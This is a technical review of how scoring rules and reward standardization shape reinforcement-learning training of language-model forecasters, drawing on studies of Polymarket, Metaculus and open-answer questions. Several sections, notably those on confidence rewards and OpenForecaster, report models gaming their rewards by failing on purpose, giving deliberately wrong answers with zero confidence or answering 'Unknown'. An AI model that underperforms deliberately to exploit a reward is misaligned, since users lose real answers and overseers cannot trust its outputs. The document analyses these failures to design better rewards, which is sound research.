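Dividing by the standard deviation scales the advantages by different factors after a yes and after a no. In the example with forecasts around 70%, the Brier rewards have a standard deviation of 0.013 after a yes and 0.031 after a no, so the division more than doubles the weight of a yes relative to a no. This changes the balance between the two outcomes, which a proper rule depends on.

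Ye and colleagues extend this analysis to questions with any number of outcomes. Their second proposition holds fixed the information the model has gathered and lets the group become very large. Each standardized update then pushes the forecast toward a tilted target, in which the probability of each outcome is proportional to

true probability of the outcome / (standard deviation of the rewards if it happens + ε)

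where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The target equals the true distribution only if the standard deviation is the same for every outcome.

For a yes-or-no question with closely spaced rollouts and a negligible ε, the formula simplifies to

odds of the target = true odds × odds of the current forecast

If the true probability and the current forecast are both 70%, the target is 84%. Once the model reaches 84%, the target is 93%, and it stays above the forecast as the forecast keeps rising. The target equals the true probability only when the current forecast is 50%, where the rewards vary equally after a yes and after a no. This fits Bereket and Leskovec's finding that standardization caused almost no bias while a model's answers were spread evenly over the scale, but increasing bias as they became concentrated near one end.

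With three or more outcomes, the tilt can also flatten a forecast or move probability from one outcome to another. Ye and colleagues prove that the tilt sharpens the forecast when the more likely outcomes have smaller standard deviations.

They also show that standardization discards information needed for optimization. Suppose a developer triples every Brier score that follows a yes and leaves the others alone. The altered rule is no longer proper. For an event with a true probability of 25%, the best report is 50% under the altered rule and 25% under the ordinary Brier score. But if ε is zero, tripling all the rewards in a group also triples their standard deviation, so both rules give the same standardized advantages and therefore the same update.

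### AlphaBet

Ye and colleagues tested this on AlphaBet, their news-searching agent, which they trained without the division. They started from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters, and trained it on 1,028 Polymarket events. The agent forecast most events on several dates, which made 3,965 training tasks. On each date it could search an archive of news published up to that day, read articles and run calculations. It produced 16 rollouts per task, and the main reward was the multi-outcome Brier score, which has a range of 2.

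On 230 later events from Forecast-Dojo, the benchmark that also supplied the training tasks, AlphaBet reduced the Brier loss from 0.731 to 0.626. The outcome it rated most likely occurred 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. To find the source of the gain, Ye and colleagues gave the original and trained models the same articles. The trained model's loss was about 0.06 lower, whereas the articles AlphaBet had found improved various models' forecasts by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, the step that standardization distorts.

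The ablation compared two pairs of models, one trained with the Brier reward and one with the log reward. The models in each pair differed only in whether their training used the division. The table shows the results after 39 training steps. Unreadable answers received the worst possible score.

| Reward and method | Brier loss | Log score | Unreadable answers of 3,188 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, standardized | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
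| Brier, not standardized | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log, standardized | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log, not standardized | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Both standardized models scored worse than the untrained model, which scored 0.731. Removing the division by the standard deviation lowered the Brier loss by about 0.09 with either reward, while switching between the Brier and log rewards changed it by less than 0.02.

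But the two gaps of 0.09 have different causes. The 121 unreadable answers add 0.076 to the loss of the standardized Brier model. Excluding each model's unreadable answers from its average shrinks the gap to about 0.04 for the Brier reward but leaves it at 0.09 for the log reward. So among readable forecasts, standardization hurt the log-trained model more.

Ye and colleagues made their main comparison on forecasts that were readable from both models in a pair. On these forecasts, removing the division significantly improved both scores and made no significant difference to accuracy. The division had mostly harmed calibration, rather than the models' ability to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones. The standardized models were more confident, so the tilt did sharpen the forecasts in these runs. The significance tests account for variation across test questions but not across repeated training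 runs. Still, the results agreed across two rewards and are supported by Bereket and Leskovec's results, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one run.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) provides related evidence from a different task, training models to state their uncertainty faithfully. In its test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the division raised the faithfulness measure by 0.06 on average.

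### Extreme forecasts on Polymarket questions

Turtel and colleagues saw the drift in their Polymarket work. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division by the standard deviation, only 7.9% were in these ranges. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with Emmanuel Macron, the model trained with standard GRPO described the probability as "extremely low, almost zero" and gave a forecast of 0.000.

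Some Polymarket questions are nearly settled when a forecaster sees them, so a large share of extreme forecasts does not prove overconfidence. But a forecast of exactly 0 for something that could happen is hard to justify. Turtel and colleagues' explanation is that dividing rewards by their standard deviation removes much of the asymmetry between an overconfident forecast's small gains and its rare large losses, which matches the eight-rollout example.

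The model trained without the division had a different problem, the mixed-language and broken answers described earlier. It isn't clear that removing the division caused them, because both models lacked the safeguards the team added later. With those safeguards and a dataset of about 100,000 questions, 13.1% of forecasts were in the extreme ranges.

### The cost of removing the division

Standardization does help in practice, because it gives the advantages in every group a mean square of 1, whatever the scoring rule. The question with the surprising yes, which contributed as much as 97 ordinary questions under the log reward, would then contribute only as much as one. A learning rate tuned for one rule would also suit another.

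Without division by the standard deviation, the scoring rule's own scale affects the size of the updates, including the rare large ones described earlier. This makes bounded rules easier to use than unbounded ones. Keeping the division to avoid those large updates would be a mistake, because it shrinks the large penalties that discourage overconfident forecasts.

Besides restoring propriety, removing the division by the standard deviation keeps small, mostly accidental differences between forecasts from causing large updates. Standardization gives rollouts that forecast 69.9%, 70% and 70.1% as large an update as rollouts that forecast 40%, 70% and 100%. Without the division, the first group has almost no effect.

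A developer can control the scale of the advantages without changing the balance between outcomes by dividing them all by a constant chosen before training. A very large ε in GRPO's formula has nearly the same effect, because it makes the differences between the standard deviations negligible.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch is a reasonable compromise for the Brier reward, because a single question's outcome hardly changes that standard deviation. It is riskier with the log reward. In a batch of 32 questions, the surprising yes from the earlier example would double the standard deviation and so halve the penalty for that forecast.

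### KL penalties

Many training programs also deduct a KL penalty, which grows as the model's answers diverge from those of a reference model, usually the model before training. The penalty shifts the optimum even when the scoring rule is proper and the program doesn't standardize. With a penalty coefficient β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference model's probability of the answer × e^(average reward / β)

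If the truth is 50% and the reference model answers 50% or 60% equally often, the best policy under the Brier reward with a penalty weight β of 0.005 gives the correct answer 88% of the time. If the truth is 1% and the reference model answers 1% or 0.1% equally often, the best policy with the same β gives the correct answer only 50.4% of the time under the Brier reward, but 94% of the time under the log reward. Even a small penalty for departing from the reference model can therefore keep a Brier-trained model from correcting its rare-event forecasts.

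Turtel and colleagues started with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.005 in their Polymarket runs. They regularly reset the reference model to the current one, so the penalty slowed the model's changes without tying it permanently to its starting point. In their later comparison of scoring rules, they used no KL penalty because it would trade forecast quality for closeness to the reference model. Ye and colleagues also set the coefficient to zero.

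Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is useful when the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences, which is accurate only for text similar to its training examples. They drop it for mathematics, where a program checks the answers by fixed rules. The same argument applies to forecasting, because its rewards come from recorded outcomes.

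## Questions with several outcomes or an open answer

A forecasting question can have more than two outcomes, such as which of three candidates will lead a party. It can also be open, with a name as the answer and no list of options. The log rule differs from the Brier and spherical rules on questions with three or more outcomes in a way it doesn't on yes-or-no questions. When the answer is open, the choice of reward can determine whether training favors correct answers at all.

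### Three candidates

Let p_k be the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that happened.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic | ln p_k |
| Brier | −(1 − p_k)² − the sum of the squares of the other probabilities |
| Spherical | p_k / √(the sum of the squares of all the probabilities) |

With two outcomes, this Brier score is twice the one used so far, so its range is 2 instead of 1. Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet with this version.

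Suppose candidate A wins. The table shows the scores of three forecasts for A, B and C.

| Forecast (A, B, C) | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% | −0.69 | −0.500 | 0.707 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | −0.69 | −0.375 | 0.816 |
| 43%, 28.5%, 28.5% | −0.84 | −0.487 | 0.730 |

The first two forecasts gave the winner, A, the same probability, so they get the same log score. The second scores better under the Brier and spherical rules because it spread the remaining probability evenly. Under both of those rules, the third forecast also beats the first, even though it gave A a lower probability. Bickel points out that students would probably find such a result unfair in an exam.

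A scoring rule is local if the score depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. With more than two outcomes, the log rule is the only strictly proper local rule, apart from rescaling. Bickel credits the proof to Shuford, Albert and Massengill.

The main step is short. Suppose the score is s(p_k) for some smooth function s, and the true probabilities are q₁, q₂ and q₃. If honesty is optimal, moving a tiny amount of probability from one outcome to another must leave the expected score unchanged, so

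q₁ s′(q₁) = q₂ s′(q₂)

With three outcomes, q₁ and q₂ can be any two positive numbers that add up to less than 1, so x s′(x) must be the same constant for every x. Only a multiple of the logarithm, plus a constant, satisfies that. With two outcomes, the condition relates only q and 1 − q, so many other rules also satisfy it.

### Should the spread matter?

*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) argues for local rules, saying it seems unreasonable for a score to depend on anything but the probability given to the actual outcome. But the paper concedes that locality alone doesn't settle which rule is better.

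The log rule penalizes a bad split between B and C only when B or C wins. A win for A gives no information about which of the other two was more likely, yet the Brier and spherical rules favor an even split when A wins, even if C never had a chance. If the true probabilities were 50%, 50% and 0%, the first forecast in the table would be exactly right but would get a lower Brier score than the second whenever A won. Its higher scores when B won would more than make up for this on average, but training would need more questions for that advantage to show.

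Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024) make a related objection in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 ruled out a stationary ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. It did not distinguish between the hypothesis that the Earth drags the ether along and the true hypothesis that there is no ether. Lewis and colleagues imagine a physicist who initially assigns 4% to no ether, 48% to a dragged ether and 48% to a stationary one. After the experiment, the first two probabilities rise to about 8% and 92%. The physicist has ruled out a false hypothesis and given the true one more probability, yet the Brier loss rises from 1.38 to 1.69.

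The usual reply is that updating on the evidence still improves the expected score. If the physicist's probabilities were accurate, the average Brier loss after the experiment would be 0.14 with the update and 0.57 without it. Lewis and colleagues argue that this reply wrongly treats the experiment as an unlucky setback. They ask whether the Brier score measures everything that makes a belief good, but the example also matters for training.

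Suppose two rollouts start from the same probabilities and only one uses an article reporting that candidate C has withdrawn. With the physicist's numbers, using the article raises the log score by 0.65 whichever of the other candidates wins. It raises the Brier score by 0.49 if the favorite wins but lowers it by 0.32 if the outsider does. The log score therefore rewards correctly ruling out an outcome more consistently than the Brier score does. The spherical score also rises in both cases, because it depends only on the ratios between the probabilities, and setting C to zero removes a term from the denominator.

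The best argument for counting the spread is that it can affect the decisions of people who use the forecasts. The multi-outcome Brier score is the sum of the scores for three separate questions, which ask whether A, B and C will each win. Someone who takes a costly precaution whenever B's chance exceeds 30% would act on a forecast of 50%, 50% and 0%, but not on one of 50%, 25% and 25%. If A wins, the precaution was wasted, and the Brier score reflects that loss. Lewis and colleagues also accept that spreading probability evenly over the false options might be good in itself, though they don't think this explains away their examples.

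A developer who wants the spread to count and also wants the log rule's emphasis on small probabilities can add the log scores of the three separate questions. The sum is strictly proper but not local. It also has the problem with eliminated options, as it would fall from −4.5 to −5.1 in the ether example. Splitting a question with several outcomes into yes-or-no questions therefore changes the reward, even with the same rule.

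None of these rules accounts for some wrong answers being closer to the truth than others. *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* raises this point in reply to an earlier version of the elimination argument. If a central bank makes no interest-rate cuts, a forecast split evenly between zero cuts and one was closer than a forecast split evenly between zero and two, but all three rules give them the same score. The ranked probability score handles ordered outcomes by applying the Brier rule to cumulative probabilities, which gives the closer forecast a loss of 0.25 and the other 0.50.

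The rules usually rank forecasters similarly. Bickel analyzed five years of a Stanford exam in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to four possible answers on each of 15 questions. The students' ranking by total score hardly depended on the rule. The rank correlation between log and quadratic scores was 0.991 for total scores, but as low as 0.906 on single questions. Group-relative training compares rollouts one question at a time, so the lower figure is more relevant to it.

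Locality also helps in practice when there are very many possible outcomes. Shao and colleagues note that computing the Brier or spherical score of a whole sentence would require the probability of every possible sentence. They avoided this by scoring each word or word fragment separately.

### Naming an answer and stating a confidence

An open forecasting question might ask who will become the next prime minister of Ukraine. A model can't list everyone who might be appointed, so developers usually ask for one name and the probability that it is correct. If the name is wrong, the log score for the full question is undefined, because the model never stated a probability for the person who got the job. The developer can instead score the probability the model gave to its answer being right, which is a yes-or-no forecast.

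If the reward depends only on this confidence score, the model does best by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues observed this when they took a model they had already trained for accuracy and trained it further on the Brier score of its confidence alone. Its accuracy fell to zero, and it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

One remedy is to apply the confidence reward only to the text after the answer. In the experiment, this kept accuracy at 62.0%, but the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUC-ROC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. The other remedy is to add a bonus for a correct answer. With a bonus of 1 and the Brier score, the AUC-ROC was 0.69 and the accuracy was 62.1%.

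### How large the bonus must be

Let λ be the bonus for a correct answer, and let p be the chance that the model's answer is right. The bonus doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so with a strictly proper rule the best confidence is still p. The expected reward for an honest model is then

V(p) = λp + G(p)

where G(p) is the expected score of an honest yes-or-no forecast, as before. The next table shows V(p) for a bonus of 1.

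| Chance of being right | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 | 1.01 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 | 1.21 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.46 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.81 |

If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected reward is p² for Brier, p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) for the log rule, and p + √(p² + (1 − p)²) for the spherical rule. The Brier and spherical columns rise from top to bottom, so the most likely answer always has the highest expected reward. The log column falls until p is about 27%, and an honest attempt has a higher expected reward than a deliberately wrong answer only when p is above about 65%.

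To favor the likeliest answer in every case, V must never fall as p rises. The slope of G is S(p, 1) − S(p, 0), because the other terms cancel for a proper rule. The condition is therefore

S(p, 0) − S(p, 1) ≤ λ for every p from 0 to 1

Damani and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient, though they write the score as a penalty, which reverses the signs. Their main theorem is that, under the Brier rule with a bonus of 1, honest confidence maximizes the expected reward for any given answer, and the most likely answer has the highest expected reward among answers with honest confidence. Every bounded strictly proper rule has some finite bonus that is large enough, but no finite bonus works in every case for a rule where the difference is unbounded, such as the log rule.

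G is convex, so its slope is lowest at p = 0 and only that point needs checking. The bonus must be at least the score for 0% confidence in a wrong answer minus the score for 0% confidence in a right one.

| Rule | Smallest sufficient bonus |
|---|---|
| Brier, −(p − y)² | 1 |
| Brier, multi-outcome version | 2 |
| Spherical | 1 |
| Beta with α = β = ½ | 1.57 |
| Log, forecasts limited to 0.1%–99.9% | 6.9 |
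| Log, no limits | none |

A bounded score still needs a large enough bonus for correct answers. If a developer adds a bonus of 1 to the version of the Brier score with a range of 2, the expected reward is 2p² − p, where p is the chance of being right. This is negative when p is below 50%, so the model would do better to fail on purpose on those questions. The log rule is safe with a floor of 0.1% and a bonus of 7, but then most of the reward comes from correctness, and the confidence score has relatively little influence unless the model is badly overconfident.

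### Deliberate failure in practice

Damani and colleagues tested the log rule's weakness with a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed it to answer −1, which was always wrong, with a confidence of 0. With the log score and a bonus of 1, the model learned to answer −1 nearly every time, and its accuracy was zero. Under this reward, a guess with honest confidence scores better on average than answering −1 only if its chance of being right is above 65%. With the Brier score, the model kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time.

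The same failure did not appear when Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA, a set of trivia-style questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The log-trained model answered 59.5% correctly and had an expected calibration error of 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for the Brier-trained model. They think the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model. Another likely reason is that the prompt in the guessing game pointed out the losing answer. Training can reinforce only what the model samples, and a model answering trivia questions may rarely produce an obviously false answer with zero confidence. That makes the log reward less dangerous in practice than in theory, but it can't be relied on to prevent the failure in a long training run.

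Adding the Brier reward to a right-or-wrong reward lowered accuracy only slightly and reduced calibration error. On HotpotQA, a model trained only on the right-or-wrong reward got 63.0% correct with a calibration error of 0.37, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for the combined reward. On mathematics problems, accuracy was 72.9% with the right-or-wrong reward and 72.7% with the combined reward, and the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

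### OpenForecaster

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of reward to forecasting in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into about 52,000 questions with short answers, usually the name of a person or place. They chose open questions partly because a model that reasons badly still gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, which makes the rewards noisy. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, using GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. A second language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one. Manual checks agreed with this kind of grading in more than 95% of cases.

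Their reward starts from the multi-outcome Brier rule. If the model names one answer with confidence q and every other answer gets a probability of zero, the score is −(1 − q)² when the answer is right and −1 − q² when it is wrong. Chandak and colleagues add 1 to both, which gives

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right

−q² if it is wrong

They acknowledge that treating all other answers as impossible is technically incorrect. But the full rule would give almost the same scores if the remaining probability were spread thinly over many names, so the approximation is poor only when the model also gives a second name a high probability.

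Damani and colleagues used this same reward, a correctness bonus of 1 plus the yes-or-no Brier score. OpenForecaster's developers call it the "Brier score", so their "Brier score" already includes a correctness bonus, and adding a separate accuracy reward raises that bonus to 2. The developers compared three rewards.

| Reward | If right | If wrong | Average with honest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
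| Accuracy alone | 1 | 0 | p |
| Brier alone | 2q − q² | −q² | p² |
| Accuracy + Brier | 1 + 2q − q² | −q² | p + p² |

On 207 validation questions from the *Guardian*, rewarding accuracy alone led to a negative average Brier score, worse than the zero a model would get by always stating 0% confidence. Rewarding the Brier score alone improved both accuracy and calibration. Combining the two rewards gave higher accuracy than Brier alone and an equal Brier score. With so few questions, a difference of a few points in accuracy would be within the sampling error. The difference in how often the models declined to answer was much larger. The model trained on Brier alone answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence in about 40% of samples, compared with about 4% for the combination.

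Chandak and colleagues explain that the Brier score alone gives little extra reward for a correct answer when confidence is low. A right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one given with the same confidence q, which is 1.4 at 70% but only 0.1 at 5%. A rollout that finds the right name on a hard question therefore gets only a small advantage over the others. Adding the accuracy reward raises the difference at 5% to 1.1.

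Overconfidence probably makes the problem worse. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, its average reward under Brier alone is 2pq − q², which is negative whenever q is more than twice p. A model that says 12% when its chance is 5% would do better to answer "Unknown", which gets 0. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares only answers with honest confidence. A bonus of 1 is just large enough for the theorem, so it leaves no margin for a model that isn't yet calibrated. With a bonus of 2, the same overconfident guess has an average reward of about 0.048, which is better than answering "Unknown".

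The team trained the final model, OpenForecaster-8B, with the combined reward on open questions and the ordinary Brier score on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They trained it on events up to April 2025 and tested it on 302 open questions from May to August, drawn from different news outlets. The model received news excerpts published at least a month before each question resolved. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 15 times its size, and was more accurate than Qwen3-235B, though less accurate than some other large models. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, it did better than DeepSeek-R1 but clearly worse than GPT-OSS-120B. Training also reduced contradictions between its forecasts on related questions by 44% on one measure and 19% on another.

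In a smaller experiment with 20,000 training questions, training on open questions raised the Brier score on the *Guardian* set from −0.009 to 0.086 and accuracy from 19.3% to 22.4%. Training on yes-or-no questions raised the Brier score only to 0.004. But training on open questions alone did not improve performance on yes-or-no questions, so the team trained on a mix of both.

### Several answers at once

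A forecast that gives only one answer and a confidence omits what the model believes about the alternatives. Rewarding such forecasts also gives the model no direct incentive to make its confidences in competing answers add up to 100%. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers per question from their trained model and added up the confidence in each distinct answer. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar types of question.

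Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, had the model list three answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. Because the errors are averaged but the bonuses are summed, the bonus for a correct answer is three times as large relative to that answer's Brier score as in the original reward. This is well above the minimum. When only one answer can be right, a separate format reward keeps the total confidence at or below 100%.

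On HotpotQA questions with some of the relevant paragraphs removed, lists of three answers contained 0.27 correct answers on average, compared with 0.22 for three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer. The lists also used about a third as much text. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses could be acceptable, the lists averaged 0.77 correct answers and the separate samples 0.65, but the first diagnosis on the list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. Puri and colleagues did not test forecasting. A list of possible prime ministers, for example, would be more useful to someone preparing for several outcomes than to someone who needs only the most likely name.

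## Which rules the forecasting studies used, and why

The Brier score is the usual reward for language models that learn to forecast. Mantic, Chandak and colleagues, and Ye and colleagues all used a version of it. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also used one in *Do Your Own Research*, where they trained an agent to search the web before forecasting. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a recipe for the company's Tinker training service, uses the Brier score too.

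A minority of the studies used the log score, and the spherical score appears mainly in comparisons. Two studies scored forecasts against something other than the outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) used market prices, and *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) used past win rates.

| Date | Study | Model | Training questions | Reward | Optimizer | Stated reason for the rule |
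|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Turtel and colleagues, Polymarket | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 10,000 from Polymarket, later 100,000 generated ones as well | Brier | GRPO with and without the division, ReMax | Proper, bounded |
| Oct 2025 | Levy | Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 7B | 512 Polymarket markets | Cross-entropy with the market price | GRPO | Proper |
| Dec 2025 | Chandak and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | About 52,000 open, 2,000 yes-or-no | Brier plus accuracy | GRPO without the division | Better than either part alone |
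| Jan 2026 | Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 generated from news | Log | GRPO without the division | Proper |
| Mar 2026 | Mantic | gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000 generated | Brier | Policy gradient, mean subtracted only | More stable than log |
| Jun 2026 | Singh and colleagues | A 7B model | American football plays | Score against past win rates | Policy gradient | Single outcomes are too noisy |
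| Aug 2026 | Turtel and colleagues, comparison | gpt-oss-120b | 7,076 generated from news | Five rules | Dr. GRPO | To compare them |
| Oct 2026 | Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 Polymarket events | Brier, multi-outcome | GRPO without the division | Needs no floor |
| Oct 2026 | Afifi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,113 from Polymarket | Brier | GRPO | Proper, bounded, customary |
| Undated | Thinking Machines | Qwen3.8-27B or GLM-5.3 | 1,024 from Prophet Arena | Brier | Not given | Proper |

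### Tested and untested reasons

Strict propriety is the most common reason in the table, but it doesn't explain why a study chose one strictly proper rule over another. It is the only reason Thinking Machines gives for using Brier, and the only one Turtel and colleagues give in *Future-as-Label* for using the log score. Levy used both squared error and cross-entropy, describing them as equally proper, but did not compare them.

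The usual argument for Brier in particular is that its scores are bounded. Turtel and colleagues made it in a footnote to their Polymarket paper, where every reinforcement-learning run used Brier. Mantic suggested that boundedness might explain why its Brier runs were more stable. Afifi and colleagues state without qualification that bounded scores give low-variance gradients, citing a later conference paper by Mantic's researchers. They also cite Turtel and colleagues for the convention of using Brier, and report no runs with another rule. Successive papers have stated the argument more firmly, but the calculations above show that boundedness makes no difference to the signal-to-noise ratio when rollouts are close together.

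Other choices of rule have better support. Damani and colleagues observed deliberate wrong answers under the log score, which is a good reason to use Brier for open questions. Chandak and colleagues tested whether to add an accuracy reward to Brier, but not whether another rule would work better with that reward. Ye and colleagues trained with both Brier and log rewards, but they were studying standardization. Only Turtel and colleagues set out to isolate the effect of the rule.

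The spherical score is the default in one study outside event forecasting, *Time Is a Feature* (2025), because it gave better results than the quadratic, logarithmic and entropy-based alternatives. The study trains diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps, on tasks such as grade-school mathematics. Its reward combines accuracy with a measure of confidence. These tasks have fixed answers, so the result may not carry over to uncertain events.

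### Outcomes as a filter

In 2024, researchers were already using scoring rules in training, but not yet as rewards for a forecaster's own probabilities. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi and colleagues used the Brier score to choose training examples. Turtel and colleagues describe the method as sampling several pieces of reasoning with forecasts for each past question, selecting those that scored well against the outcome, and fine-tuning a model to imitate them.

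This kind of selection can remove the incentive to report the true probability, which is what makes a rule proper. In the earlier example, the four forecasts were 10%, 20%, 30% and 60% for an event with a true probability of 30%. If the developer keeps only the best-scoring forecast, the model imitates 60% after a yes and 10% after a no, but never 30%, the correct answer. The choice of rule also makes no difference, because all proper rules rank forecasts on a single yes-or-no question in the same order.

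In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), the model writes a passage, a reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a question, and the training objective is the score those probabilities receive. With any strictly proper rule, the objective is highest when the reader's forecast matches the true distribution. The model therefore has an incentive to word its claims with the right amount of confidence, since a passage that sounds too certain would lead the reader to an overconfident forecast.

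In February 2025, Turtel and colleagues trained forecasting models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They preferred whichever forecast came closer to the outcome, which again uses only the order of the scores, not their size. If an event has a true probability of 70%, a forecast of 99% comes closer than a forecast of 70% in seven cases out of ten, so most of these pairs train the model to exaggerate.

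DPO limits the drift by penalizing departures from the original model, but the limit can be very loose. Turtel and colleagues used DPO as a baseline in their Polymarket work, with a penalty coefficient of 0.1. At that setting, the loss in this example is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of answering 99% rather than 70% by (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800. A short run would stop far earlier, but it would still move the model in the wrong direction, toward 99%.

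### Brier rewards on Polymarket

Turtel and colleagues moved to a negative Brier reward in May 2025, which penalizes large errors more than small ones. They tried both GRPO and ReMax. Their version of ReMax subtracts a learned estimate of the reward instead of the group mean and doesn't divide by a standard deviation. They tested the models on 1,265 later Polymarket questions.

| Forecaster | Brier loss | Calibration error |
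|---|---|---|
| Untrained 14B model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven samples combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained with GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The ReMax model's forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of o1, a much larger model. The GRPO model's lead over o1 was nearly as large but not statistically significant. Both were still much less accurate than Polymarket's prices, which reflected far more information than a few headlines. Training closed about 40% of the accuracy gap between the untrained model and those prices.

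An earlier ReMax model, trained on 10,000 questions, had a Brier loss of 0.199. Adding 100,000 generated questions and combining seven forecasts lowered the loss to 0.190, but the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Turtel and colleagues also simulated trading. The simulation bought one "yes" share when the model's probability was above the market price and one "no" share when it was below. Each trade cost an extra cent to cover fees and price movements. Over all the questions, the ReMax model made $52, about 4 cents per question, and o1 made $39, about 3 cents per question. A model can make money this way even if it is less accurate than the market overall, as long as its probabilities tend to fall on the profitable side of the price.

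The simulated profit is a scoring rule. The forecast affects it only by being above or below the market price, so the rule puts all its weight at that price. If a share costs 40 cents, forecasts of 41% and 99% lead to the same trade and the same profit. Simulated profit is therefore a weak measure of calibration and would be a poor reward for training.

### A log reward from the same company

Eight months later, Turtel and several of the same coauthors used the log score in *Future-as-Label*, with a floor of 0.001 on the forecasts. They trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions that a program generated from news. They tested it on 500 more generated questions and 293 questions written by people on Metaculus.

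| Model | Log score, Metaculus | Brier loss, Metaculus | Log score, generated | Brier loss, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | −0.721 | 0.247 | −0.717 | 0.243 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | −0.574 | 0.179 | −0.598 | 0.198 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | −0.683 | 0.211 | −0.714 | 0.226 |

On both sets, the trained model beat one with seven times as many parameters. Its calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.10 on Metaculus and from 0.17 to 0.06 on the generated questions. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model lowered its Metaculus Brier loss only to 0.239, so training helped much more than averaging out noise.

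Always answering 50% would have scored −0.693 under the log rule and 0.25 under Brier. On the generated questions, the untrained Qwen3-235B did better than this baseline under Brier but worse under the log rule. A modest number of confident mistakes is enough to produce this difference. The result also means the untrained models had a lot of overconfidence that a log reward could correct.

Turtel and colleagues subtracted only the group mean in these runs, which they had earlier described as safer with a bounded score. Yet they report that performance improved steadily throughout training. This is some evidence that a log reward with a floor can be stable without dividing by the standard deviation, although they did not train a Brier version for comparison.

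### Market prices as targets

In his main experiments, Levy, then at Oxford, replaced the outcome with a market price. He trained small Qwen2.5 models on the 512 Polymarket markets with the most trading, and gave each model a short news summary for each question. For a price m and a forecast p, the reward was the negative cross-entropy:

m ln p + (1 − m) ln(1 − p)

The reward is the expected log score of the forecast if the market price is the true probability. Training doesn't have to wait for markets to resolve, and the outcome adds no noise to the reward.

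In the four-rollout example, a price of 30% and a squared-error reward of −(p − 0.3)² give each forecast exactly the average advantage it would get from the Brier reward if the true probability were 30%, so the advantage has the right sign from the first question. With single outcomes, the 60% forecast's advantage averages −0.055 with a standard deviation of 0.275, so it takes about 25 such questions for the average effect to equal its standard error.

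A fixed target also makes standardization much less harmful, because there are no separate yes and no cases for the division to weight differently.

The disadvantage of market rewards is that the model learns to predict the price, including any systematic errors. If traders overpay for long shots, for example, the model will overestimate their chances too. Random pricing errors are less of a problem because they tend to cancel out over many questions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the choice between outcome and market rewards as a tradeoff between variance and bias.

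Levy measured the effect of outcome noise in a separate experiment, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. The first model received a squared-error reward based on the correct answer. For the second, Levy treated each correct answer as a probability and replaced it with a random draw of 0 or 100, so an answer of 60 became 100 in 60% of cases. The third was rewarded only for its formatting. After 512 examples, the first model answered about 75% of problems correctly, the second 65% and the third 67.5%, so training on random outcomes worked no better than rewarding formatting alone.

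But Levy also divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, which distorts training on random outcomes. In a note added in October 2026, he says he regrets this and that it weakens his outcome-based results, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gap between the first two models came from noise alone.

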